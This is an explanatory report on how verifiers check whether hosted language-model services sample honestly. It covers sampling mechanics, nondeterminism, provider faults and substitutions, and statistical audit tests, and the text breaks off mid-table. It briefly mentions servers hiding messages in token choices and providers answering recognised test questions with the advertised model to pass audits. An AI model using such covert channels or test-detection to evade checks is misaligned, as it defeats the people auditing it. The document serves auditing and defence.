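# Verifying that a hosted language model samples from its stated distribution

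## What does it mean for a hosted model to sample honestly?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A much smaller piece of code then uses random numbers to pick one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. Most people use such models through a hosted service, where a company, the provider, runs the model on its own computers and returns the finished text but not the probabilities or the random numbers.

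*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on proving model outputs cryptographically, lists what a client cannot tell from the text: which model produced it, whether the provider compressed the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it used the randomness it had promised. A verifier is anyone who tries to find out, whether a user, an auditor or a member of the public. The verifier compares the service with its specification, which is everything the provider states about it: the weights, the number format, any hidden prompt that goes before the user's text, and the settings of the random draw. The specification and the text so far determine a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are the stated distribution, and a provider samples honestly when it draws each token from that distribution.

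### From scores to a token

The model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit. Suppose a user asks the model to pick one of three restaurants, A, B or C, and the model gives those tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, with all other logits low enough to ignore. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The three powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

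Providers often adjust these numbers before the draw. Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. At temperature 0, the software takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampling rule is the whole procedure that turns logits and random numbers into one token, and the order of its steps affects which tokens can be drawn. With T = 2 and a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps A and B if it applies top-p first, and all three tokens if it applies the temperature first.

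One way to make the draw is inverse-CDF sampling, after the cumulative distribution function. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that A occupies the stretch up to 0.665, B the stretch from there to 0.910, and C the rest. The software draws one number u evenly between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose stretch contains it. With u = 0.70 the answer is B. The same u can give a different answer under different settings:

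| Setting | A | B | C | Token at u = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | B |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | A |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | B |
| T = 1, top-k of 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | A |

Most modern serving software makes the draw differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking hosted models, explains that engines such as the open-source vLLM use the Gumbel-max trick because it is more efficient on graphics processors (GPUs). The software draws a separate u for every token, converts it into noise g = −ln(−ln u), adds T times g to the token's logit and returns the token with the highest total. Suppose the three values of u are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The noise values are then −0.186, 1.500 and 0.367, and the totals at temperature 1 are 1.814, 2.500 and 0.367, so the software returns B.

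Picking the highest total gives each token its softmax probability. The quantity −ln u is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens, on average, once per unit of time. Picking the highest total is the same as dividing each token's waiting time by *e* raised to its logit and picking the shortest. A's event then arrives at a rate of 7.389, B's at 2.718 and C's at 1. The chance that A's comes first is its share of the total rate, 7.389 out of 11.107, or 0.665.

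Both procedures are deterministic once the random numbers are fixed. Those numbers come from a generator that expands one starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed gives the same u = 0.70 for inverse-CDF sampling, or the same 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50 for Gumbel-max, so with the same logits the result is B every time. To repeat a draw, a verifier must know both the seed and which procedure the provider runs, because inverse-CDF sampling uses one random number for each output token, while Gumbel-max uses one per vocabulary entry for each output token.

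### Three claims that can fail separately

A provider samples honestly if the logits come from the stated model, the provider applies the stated sampling rule to them, and nobody steers the random numbers or selects among them afterwards. Solberg expresses these conditions in one equation, y = F(W, x, r), where F covers both the model's arithmetic and the sampling rule. The output y must follow from the prompt x, weights W that the provider has fixed with a public commitment (a short published value that ties the provider to those weights), and a seed r that the server did not choose.

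A provider might save money by changing the model, serving a coarser copy of the weights so that A's logit comes out at 1.6 instead of 2. The probabilities become 0.571, 0.313 and 0.115. The sampler still works as stated, with a fair random number, and at u = 0.70 it returns B, the same token the honest service would have sent.

The sampling rule can also fail on its own. The same u gives A if the provider runs the right model but sets the temperature to 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues describe a cruder version of this failure in their criticism of activation fingerprints, which are compressed records of a model's internal values that a verifier recomputes and compares. A malicious provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over that text and produce valid fingerprints. The check shows that the model can process the text, but not whether the model's probabilities had any part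 in choosing it.

Now suppose that restaurant C pays the provider a commission. The provider runs the right model, gets logits of 2, 1 and 0, and applies the right rule at temperature 1. But it tries one seed after another until u lands above 0.910. This takes about eleven attempts on average and very little compute, since the logits are already available. When a seed gives u = 0.95, the provider returns C and discloses that seed. A verifier who repeats the calculation finds that the logits, rule and token are all correct, yet the provider has made a recommendation that should appear 9% of the time almost certain. Repeating the calculation does not show how the provider chose the seed, so a later part of the inquiry covers who should choose the random numbers.

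### Why two honest runs can disagree

Two honest runs of a model often produce different tokens, even with the same prompt and seed. This makes it difficult for someone with a copy of the model to settle the first two claims by rerunning a prompt and comparing the tokens.

Models compute in floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, and round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

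The order of additions depends mostly on how many requests the server handles at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, w, x, y and z, on a GPU with two processing units. If one sum is waiting, the GPU splits it to keep both units busy and computes (w + x) + (y + z). If four sums are waiting, each unit takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right. Providers group customers' requests into batches whose size rises and falls with traffic, so the order used for one customer's request depends on how many other customers are using the service.

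Thinking Machines Lab found that differences between runs are largely not caused by the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish, despite this being a common explanation. Multiplying the same matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with unmodified serving software. In those tests, only certain routines for integer-compressed weights were truly random from run to run, and the other differences had identifiable causes. Number format had the largest effect, followed by the implementation of attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another) and the GPU model. Batch size had a smaller effect.

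Such differences are tiny, and most draws still give the same token. In the restaurant example, a logit of 1.999 in place of 2 moves the boundary between A and B from 0.6652 to 0.6650. A draw of u = 0.70 still gives B, but u = 0.6651 now gives B instead of A. Once one token changes, every later probability depends on a different text, so the two answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. Decoding at temperature 0 is greedy and uses no random numbers, so any variation had to come from the arithmetic. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"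 and 8 as "New York City".

Karvonen and colleagues call such variation between honest runs benign numerical noise. A verifier has to allow for it, and any allowance also lets a dishonest provider make some changes without being detected.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Engineers can remove much of the noise at its source. A kernel is a small GPU program for one operation, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the operations in a language model that sum over many values, and with them all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower, because standard kernels vary the order of addition to keep the GPU busy. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved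 the attention kernel.

Other developers took up the idea within two weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its adoption in SGLang, another open-source serving engine. The slowdown looked worse under heavier use. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which adding one request that needed determinism to ten that did not forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. Zhao and colleagues put the loss at up to 74%. Their system keeps the fast kernels but controls their inputs by processing each prompt alone and padding every later step to one fixed batch size. It also ties the random-number generator to the request instead of its slot in the batch, since a request that changed slots could otherwise receive a different u.

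By November 2026 the slowdown had become small, at least in research systems. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the kernel choices that depend on the batch, and tunes them to the expected traffic. Its system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. For each of three models, all 512 seeded responses sampled at temperature 1 repeated bit for bit in other batches. In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded responses changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the batch used different settings (greedy decoding or top-p).

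Among large developers, the Chinese company DeepSeek has publicly described the most extensive use of batch-invariant kernels. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes using them from training through serving and calls the overhead in generating text negligible. In general-purpose software, operators must still switch the feature on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* labels it a beta feature and warns that it may slow the service.

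Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the engine split a long prompt, and whether it reused earlier results. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched on every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed and in none of 90 when the engine split the prompt.

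A more basic limit for an outside verifier is that these systems guarantee identical bits only within one deployment. Zhao and colleagues expressly exclude other GPU models, kernel versions, number formats and ways of splitting a model across GPUs. Cankaya argues that verification doesn't need special kernels, because ordinary runs match exactly once the verifier knows the hardware, the software versions, the number format, how the model is split across GPUs and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes just one integer per forward pass, but the provider must be willing to keep that log and disclose the other settings.

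Determinism is also different from honesty. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that returns all-zero logits and the same token for every request, which is deterministic but useless. The provider that searched for a seed favouring restaurant C would benefit from deterministic kernels, because its chosen answer would then repeat bit for bit.

### What the verifier can see

How much of this anyone can check depends on their access. Most customers see only the output text. A single answer of B is weak evidence, because B is a plausible draw from almost any distribution over the three restaurants. Customers can repeat the question and count the answers, but estimating B's probability of 0.245 with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,850 answers, and that covers only one token in one context.

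Some services also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, usually for the chosen token and a few alternatives. In the example these would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the customer could read the whole distribution from one answer. But the provider reports these values itself, and nothing guarantees that it computed them from the stated weights. They also give no information about where u came from.

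A verifier can check much more when the model's weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them. The verifier can run a reference implementation, which is a trusted copy of the model and the sampling rule, and compare its logits or tokens with the provider's, allowing for benign noise. With the seed, the verifier can also replay the response and check whether the same token appears at each position. A hidden prompt can still interfere with these checks, because a verifier who lacks it computes probabilities for the wrong text.

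Outsiders cannot use replay on closed models because providers keep the weights secret. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can still use their methods on its own traffic, which helps it catch faults but gives customers no independent evidence. A provider can also give an auditor privileged access to the weights. The auditor can then run the same checks that anyone can run on an open model, provided that the audited weights are the ones used to serve customers. The public has to trust the auditor's result.

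## How do served outputs come to differ from what is stated?

The best-documented failure of a sampling rule was a software bug at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2025, the bug sometimes excluded the most likely next token from sampling. Other departures from the stated distribution save the provider money, and a provider could also steer its outputs deliberately. A customer who sees only a poor answer can rarely tell which of these caused it.

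### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token when Claude ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Claude computed token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the chips work natively in 32 bits, and the compiler (the program that translates the model's code into chip instructions) could move some operations to 32 bits. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely then identified different ones. Engineers noticed the missing tokens in requests at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.

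On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. The software found the most likely tokens with an approximate top-k routine, which is faster than an exact one. The routine should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or not depending on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

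In the restaurant example, losing A raises B's probability to 0.731 and C's to 0.269. The service then never recommends A, the model's most probable choice, although the model's logits are correct.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It also rolled back the change in Opus 3 on 12 September, after user complaints fitted the pattern, and in Sonnet 4 as a precaution, since engineers could not reproduce the bug there. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the problem in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. The fault therefore lasted about ten days in Haiku 3.5 and up to seventeen in Opus 3. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic the fault affected.

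The percentages in the postmortem describe a different fault, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A third fault gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Karvonen and colleagues attribute those characters to the missing top token, but Anthropic describes the two faults as separate.

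Anthropic's evaluations missed the three faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its answer to a benchmark question can be correct despite a wrong token. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made it hard to trace the complaints to a single cause. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k routine, which is slightly less efficient, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

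A later set of incidents left the model and its sampler intact. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times.
- From 26 March a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour.
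- On 16 April a new line in the hidden prompt told the model to keep most final responses under 100 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April, and customers who used the models directly through its API saw no effect. In each case the model may have sampled correctly, given the text and settings it received. Whether the service departed from its specification depends on what Anthropic had stated. It announced the effort change inside the product. If a provider has never published or committed to a prompt, customers have nothing to compare the hidden one with.

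### Cheaper models under the same name

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two motives for serving a different model under the advertised name. If the substitute is cheaper to run, the provider keeps the difference in cost. A provider may also send some customers' requests to a less busy model when many customers want the same one.

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, is the least conspicuous way for a provider to cut costs. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 405 at 8 bits and 203 at 4 bits. Replacing it with a 70-billion-weight model from the same family reduces the memory needed to 140 gigabytes, even at 16 bits. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways to cut costs. Many large models contain blocks called experts but use only a few of them for each token, and a provider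 can reduce that number. It can also skip layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, shorten the hidden reasoning or reuse an answer stored from a similar request.

A provider can substitute a coarser copy of the model on only some requests. If it sends 20% of requests to the copy from the restaurant example, which gives A a probability of 0.571, customers as a whole receive A 64.6% of the time instead of 66.5%. Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that recognises likely test questions and answers only those with the advertised model.

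The strongest evidence of substitution concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. The services' addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. The researchers tested three popular services under eight model names each, using a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers matched a model other than the one named. Two services' GPT-5 resembled the small open model GLM-4-9B, and the third's GPT-4o-mini resembled another small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

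Buyers could easily miss that Qwen2.5-7B was being served in place of GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%. Their scores differed widely only on competition mathematics, at 3.3% and 14.4%.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a match does not prove which model ran, or that the seller meant to deceive. In a controlled trial, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, far too few to explain 11 failures out of 24. But saving money does not explain four of the 11 failures, where the tool matched the service to a larger or newer model than the one named, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The largest loss of accuracy also occurred where the tool matched the service to the named model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the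 three resellers, and the audit did not establish why.

### Kimi K2 across vendors

Tests have also covered established companies that serve open models. Gao and colleagues surveyed commercial endpoints, and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, ran its own testing programme. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, and many vendors sell access to it. Users complained that some vendors' versions were poor at tool calling, in which the model calls another program, for example to search the web.

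Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends every vendor the same 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. The main similarity score, F1, depends only on whether each response ended in a tool call. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the vendor's tool calls that fell on requests where Moonshot's service also made one, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor matched. A second score is the share of tool calls written in the required format.

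Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's tests, in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. The model samples at random, so even an honest copy will not score 100%, and these results may be less bad than they sound. In the round of 15 November 2025, repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 76% for K2 Thinking, tested at temperature 1, and 84% for the older K2 0905, tested at 0.6. At 76%, two runs that each make 1,960 tool calls agree on only about 1,490 of them. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% for K2 Thinking and above 80% for K2 0905.

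In that round, 12 of 14 services reached the threshold for K2 Thinking. NovitaAI narrowly missed it with 72.2%, and Chutes scored 68.1%. For K2 0905, 13 of 15 passed, while Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. Nebius made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 by Moonshot's service. The similarity and format scores often diverged. Groq failed on similarity although all its calls had the right format, while Together passed on similarity with only 72% of its calls in the right format.

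Many of these failures look like mistakes. Moonshot's advice to vendors covers outdated software, wrongly named tool calls and the lack of a step that forces calls into the right format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends copies of K2 with an updated chat template, the code that formats a conversation as a single text for the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to misused sampling settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

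The successor test first checks that a vendor enforces such settings too. It then runs longer benchmarks, including one meant to expose quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of vendors, but its announcement lists only its own scores. Even a complete leaderboard would not distinguish cost-cutting from carelessness, since excessive quantization and an old template can both lead to a low score.

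### Speculative decoding

Song's list of savings also includes the misuse of speculative decoding, a legitimate technique that speeds up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens ahead. The large model processes all the drafts in one pass, which takes little longer than producing a single token. The software then goes through the drafts in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's, both after adjustments such as temperature and top-p. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and samples a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q).

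Let p be the restaurant probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for A, B and C, and suppose the small model's probabilities, q, are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The software always accepts a draft of A, so 40% of cases end in an accepted A. It accepts a draft of B with probability 0.245/0.40 and a draft of C with probability 0.090/0.20, so B and C are output with probabilities 0.245 and 0.090. In the remaining 26.5% of cases it rejects the draft and always replaces it with A, because only A has a larger p than q. A's total is therefore 0.40 + 0.265 = 0.665.

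The same argument works for any two models. The chance that the small model drafts token x and the software accepts it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q). Because the values of p add up to 1, this equals Σ max(0, p − q), which is also the sum that the replacement weights are divided by to make them probabilities. The replacement step therefore adds max(0, p(x) − q(x)) to the chance of x, bringing the total to p(x), the large model's probability. A small model that predicts the large one poorly slows the service but doesn't change the distribution.

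A provider can gain speed by accepting more draft tokens than the exact rule allows. One looser rule keeps any draft token that the large model gives a probability of at least 0.2, and otherwise samples a new token from the large model. Keeping every draft token without checking it takes the least compute.

| Acceptance rule | A | B | C | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 73.5% |
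| Keep if p is at least 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.449 | 0.018 | 80% |
| Keep everything | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 100% |

With four tokens drafted at a time and these acceptance rates at every position, the exact rule yields about 2.96 tokens per pass of the large model, and the 0.2 threshold yields about 3.36, a gain of 13%. But the threshold also nearly doubles B's probability and almost eliminates C.

Speculative decoding with the exact rule preserves the probabilities, but it uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so the same seed can produce a different token. For a check that uses the seed, the specification therefore has to include whether and how the provider uses speculative decoding.

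### Steering the draw on purpose

A provider that favours certain outputs profits from what the answer says or how long it is, not from saving computing. The provider that takes a commission from restaurant C can raise C's share from 9% to 17% by drawing just once more whenever the first draw is not C. A provider that charges by the token could lengthen answers by making the token that ends them slightly less likely, and one that charges a flat monthly fee could shorten them by making it slightly more likely. Whoever controls the server could also hide messages in the choice among plausible tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues point to parallel work on detecting this. Watermarking uses the same choice to mark text as machine-made.

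Anthropic's incident reports, Moonshot's vendor tests and the audit by Zhang and colleagues contain no case of a provider deliberately steering the sampling. None of them was designed to find one, so this is weak evidence that it does not happen. Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models, but customers cannot confirm this. Song's proof system is designed mainly against providers that cut costs, and it explicitly excludes small changes to the sampling by a provider that has done all the computation.

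### Which claim each departure breaks

Honest sampling requires the stated model, the stated rule and random numbers that nobody steers. The departures divide as follows:

| Departure | Claim that fails |
|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, quantized or smaller models, fewer experts | Stated model |
| Shortened context, changed hidden prompt | Stated model, because it computes logits for the wrong text |
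| Lost top token, wrong temperature or top-p, loose acceptance of drafts | Stated sampling rule |
| Repeated draws until a preferred answer appears | Unsteered random numbers |
| Stored answers to repeated requests | Unsteered random numbers |

A provider may have sampled a stored answer correctly the first time, but later customers receive that same answer instead of a new sample. If the large model never checks the small model's drafts, both the first and second claims are false, because the small model alone chose the tokens. Anthropic's fault with Thai and Chinese characters could fall under either claim, since the company describes wrong probabilities without saying whether the error arose in the logits or afterwards.

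## What can be learned from the outputs alone?

A customer who receives only text can test the stated distribution by comparing the service's answers with a reference. In a goodness-of-fit test, the reference is a set of known probabilities, and in a two-sample test, it is a second set of answers drawn from a trusted copy of the model. The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference have the same distribution. Before looking at any answers, the customer fixes the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that an honest service fails the test and is usually set at 5%. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a real difference.

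### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the specification gives restaurant C a probability of 0.090, but the verifier suspects that the service recommends it with probability 0.100. The verifier asks the question n times and calculates C's share of the answers. If the service recommends C with probability p, this share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.286/√n when p is 0.090 and 0.300/√n when p is 0.100.

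An honest share lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so the verifier raises the alarm above 0.090 + 1.645 × 0.286/√n. To catch the dishonest service 90% of the time, this threshold must lie 1.282 standard deviations below 0.100, at 0.100 − 1.282 × 0.300/√n. Setting the two expressions equal gives

√n = (1.645 × 0.286 + 1.282 × 0.300) / (0.100 − 0.090) ≈ 85.5,

so n is about 7,300. The difference between the probabilities is in the denominator of √n, so n grows with the inverse square of that difference. The standard deviations in the numerator change little.

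| C's true probability | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.172 (one extra draw whenever the first is not C) | 140 |
| 0.110 | 1,900 |
| 0.100 | 7,300 |
| 0.095 | 28,700 |
| 0.091 | 704,000 |

These figures assume that the verifier knows the stated probability exactly and looks only for an increase. If the verifier has to estimate that probability from samples too, telling 0.090 from 0.100 takes about 14,700 answers from each distribution.

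A change is much harder to detect when the provider applies it to only some requests. The coarse copy of the model from the earlier example lowers A's probability from 0.665 to 0.571, which a test can detect after about 225 answers. If the provider sends only a fifth of requests to that copy, the difference shrinks to a fifth of its size and the test needs about 5,500 answers.

By the same arithmetic, these tests tolerate benign numerical noise. A test would need about 38 million answers to detect the earlier example, a logit of 1.999 instead of 2.

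### Comparing two sets of texts

An audit of a few hundred answers has to combine evidence from many tokens and prompts. Longer answers contain more evidence, but they almost never repeat, so the verifier can't rely on counting how often each one appears. With 25 prompts and 50-token answers from Llama 3, there are about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ possible combinations of prompt and answer (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*).

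Their test measures similarity instead. It takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token, a score called the Hamming kernel, k. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E is an average, y and y′ are reference answers, and z and z′ are answers from the service. With one-token answers, k is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Two honest restaurant recommendations match 51.1% of the time, two from the coarse copy match 43.8% of the time, and one of each match 46.7% of the time. The MMD is about 0.014. It would be 0 if the distributions were the same.

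In a finite sample, the estimate is rarely 0 even for an honest service. The verifier therefore draws both sets from the reference 1,000 times and records the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of these comparisons with an MMD at least as large as the service's, and the service fails if the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm rate. A verifier with few reference answers can instead mix them with the service's answers and repeatedly split the mixture into two sets at random.

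The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in which tokens occur together. Suppose one service answers "A A" or "B B" with equal probability, and another answers "A B" or "B A" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but the MMD is 0 because A appears half the time in each position for both. Gao and colleagues also tried kernels that detect every possible difference given enough data, but these had much less power in small samples.

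Using ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia passages, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It detected a wrong temperature more reliably, in 97% to 100% of trials where the service used 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Its power against 8-bit copies was 100% for Llama 3 70B, 79% for Llama 3 8B, and 6% for Gemma 2 9B, which is no better than the false-alarm rate.

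In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models for nine providers. They compared characters, because services often return text without marking the tokens, and this reduced the test's power. They accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

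The 20 passes are less informative than they look. When Gao and colleagues ran the same audit on their own 8-bit copies of the models, it caught the two 70B copies at least 92% of the time but the two 8B copies at most 12% of the time. Together AI passed on all four models, although it had disclosed that it used quantization.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times also makes an audit easy for a provider to recognise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take their prompts from real conversations and send each one to the service only once. The verifier instead generates 100 answers to each prompt locally, using a reference implementation.

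To score each answer, the reference implementation ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer made up of predictable tokens gets a low score. The verifier then expresses the position of the service's score among the 100 reference scores as a number r from 0 to 1, breaking ties at random.

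If the service is honest, r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. In the restaurant example, A, B and C are first, second and third on the list, so a recommendation of A has the lowest score and ties with 66.5% of reference answers. Breaking the tie places r at random between 0 and 0.665. A recommendation of B places r between 0.665 and 0.910, and C places it above 0.910. This is inverse-CDF sampling run backwards, from the token to a random number that could have produced it. An honest service recommends each restaurant with probability equal to the length of its interval, so r is uniform. The coarse copy recommends A only 57.1% of the time, so too few values of r fall below 0.665.

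After n prompts the verifier sorts the values of r and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With 100 prompts, this compares the sorted values with the evenly spaced points 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. A large total means that the values bunch together somewhere.

Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test, allowing each 100 calls to the service. They varied the share of requests that went to a quantized copy from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that flagged the service at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

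| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test was better at detecting 4-bit copies, but it was useless against 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma. Switching to programming or mathematics prompts did not help. The 8-bit weights probably change the probabilities too little to detect from 100 answers. Zhu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of how token probabilities fall with rank, that their test also needs a sample that grows with the inverse square of the change.

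The test did better with hidden prompts meant to disable a model's safety training, scoring at least 0.858 in six cases. It was also more sensitive than MMD to a wrong temperature or top-p. On live services, it flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita. In most trials, it did not flag Gemma 2 9B at Nebius or Mistral 7B at Hugging Face. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the three models on a different type of GPU, and the test flagged them in 6% to 9% of trials.

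The method requires a copy of the weights and 10,000 local generations per audit, so it cannot check closed models and is expensive to run on very large open ones.

### Counting answers to fixed questions

A verifier can avoid running the model itself by asking questions with only a few possible answers and getting the reference probabilities from a service it trusts. In August 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V4 Flash in *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a project of the Chinese company Tencent. They wrote 12 prompts that ask the model to choose at random among two to four digits, with equal or stated weights. They fixed the prompts and the analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick the questions that made a service look bad.

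DeepSeek's own service returned log-probabilities for each prompt, which gave the reference probability π of every permitted digit. Any digit expected less than once in 50 answers went into a category called OTHER, along with every response that wasn't a permitted digit, including blanks and longer text. Wu and colleagues then sent each prompt 50 times to each service at temperature 1, accepting one token per answer.

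They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ θ ln(θ/π), where θ is the service's probability for a category. It is 0 when the distributions agree and about 0.019 for the coarse copy in the restaurant example. For small changes, it is proportional to the square of the change in probability. Estimates from 50 answers are too high on average because random variation adds to the measured difference. The researchers therefore simulated 20,000 samples from an honest service for each prompt, subtracted the average score of these samples from the measured score, and averaged the results over the 12 prompts.

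Testing several services raises the chance of a false alarm. If seven honest services are tested independently, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 30% chance that at least one fails. The Holm correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

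| Service | Corrected mean divergence | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.0007 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.1185 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.1250 | 37.1% |
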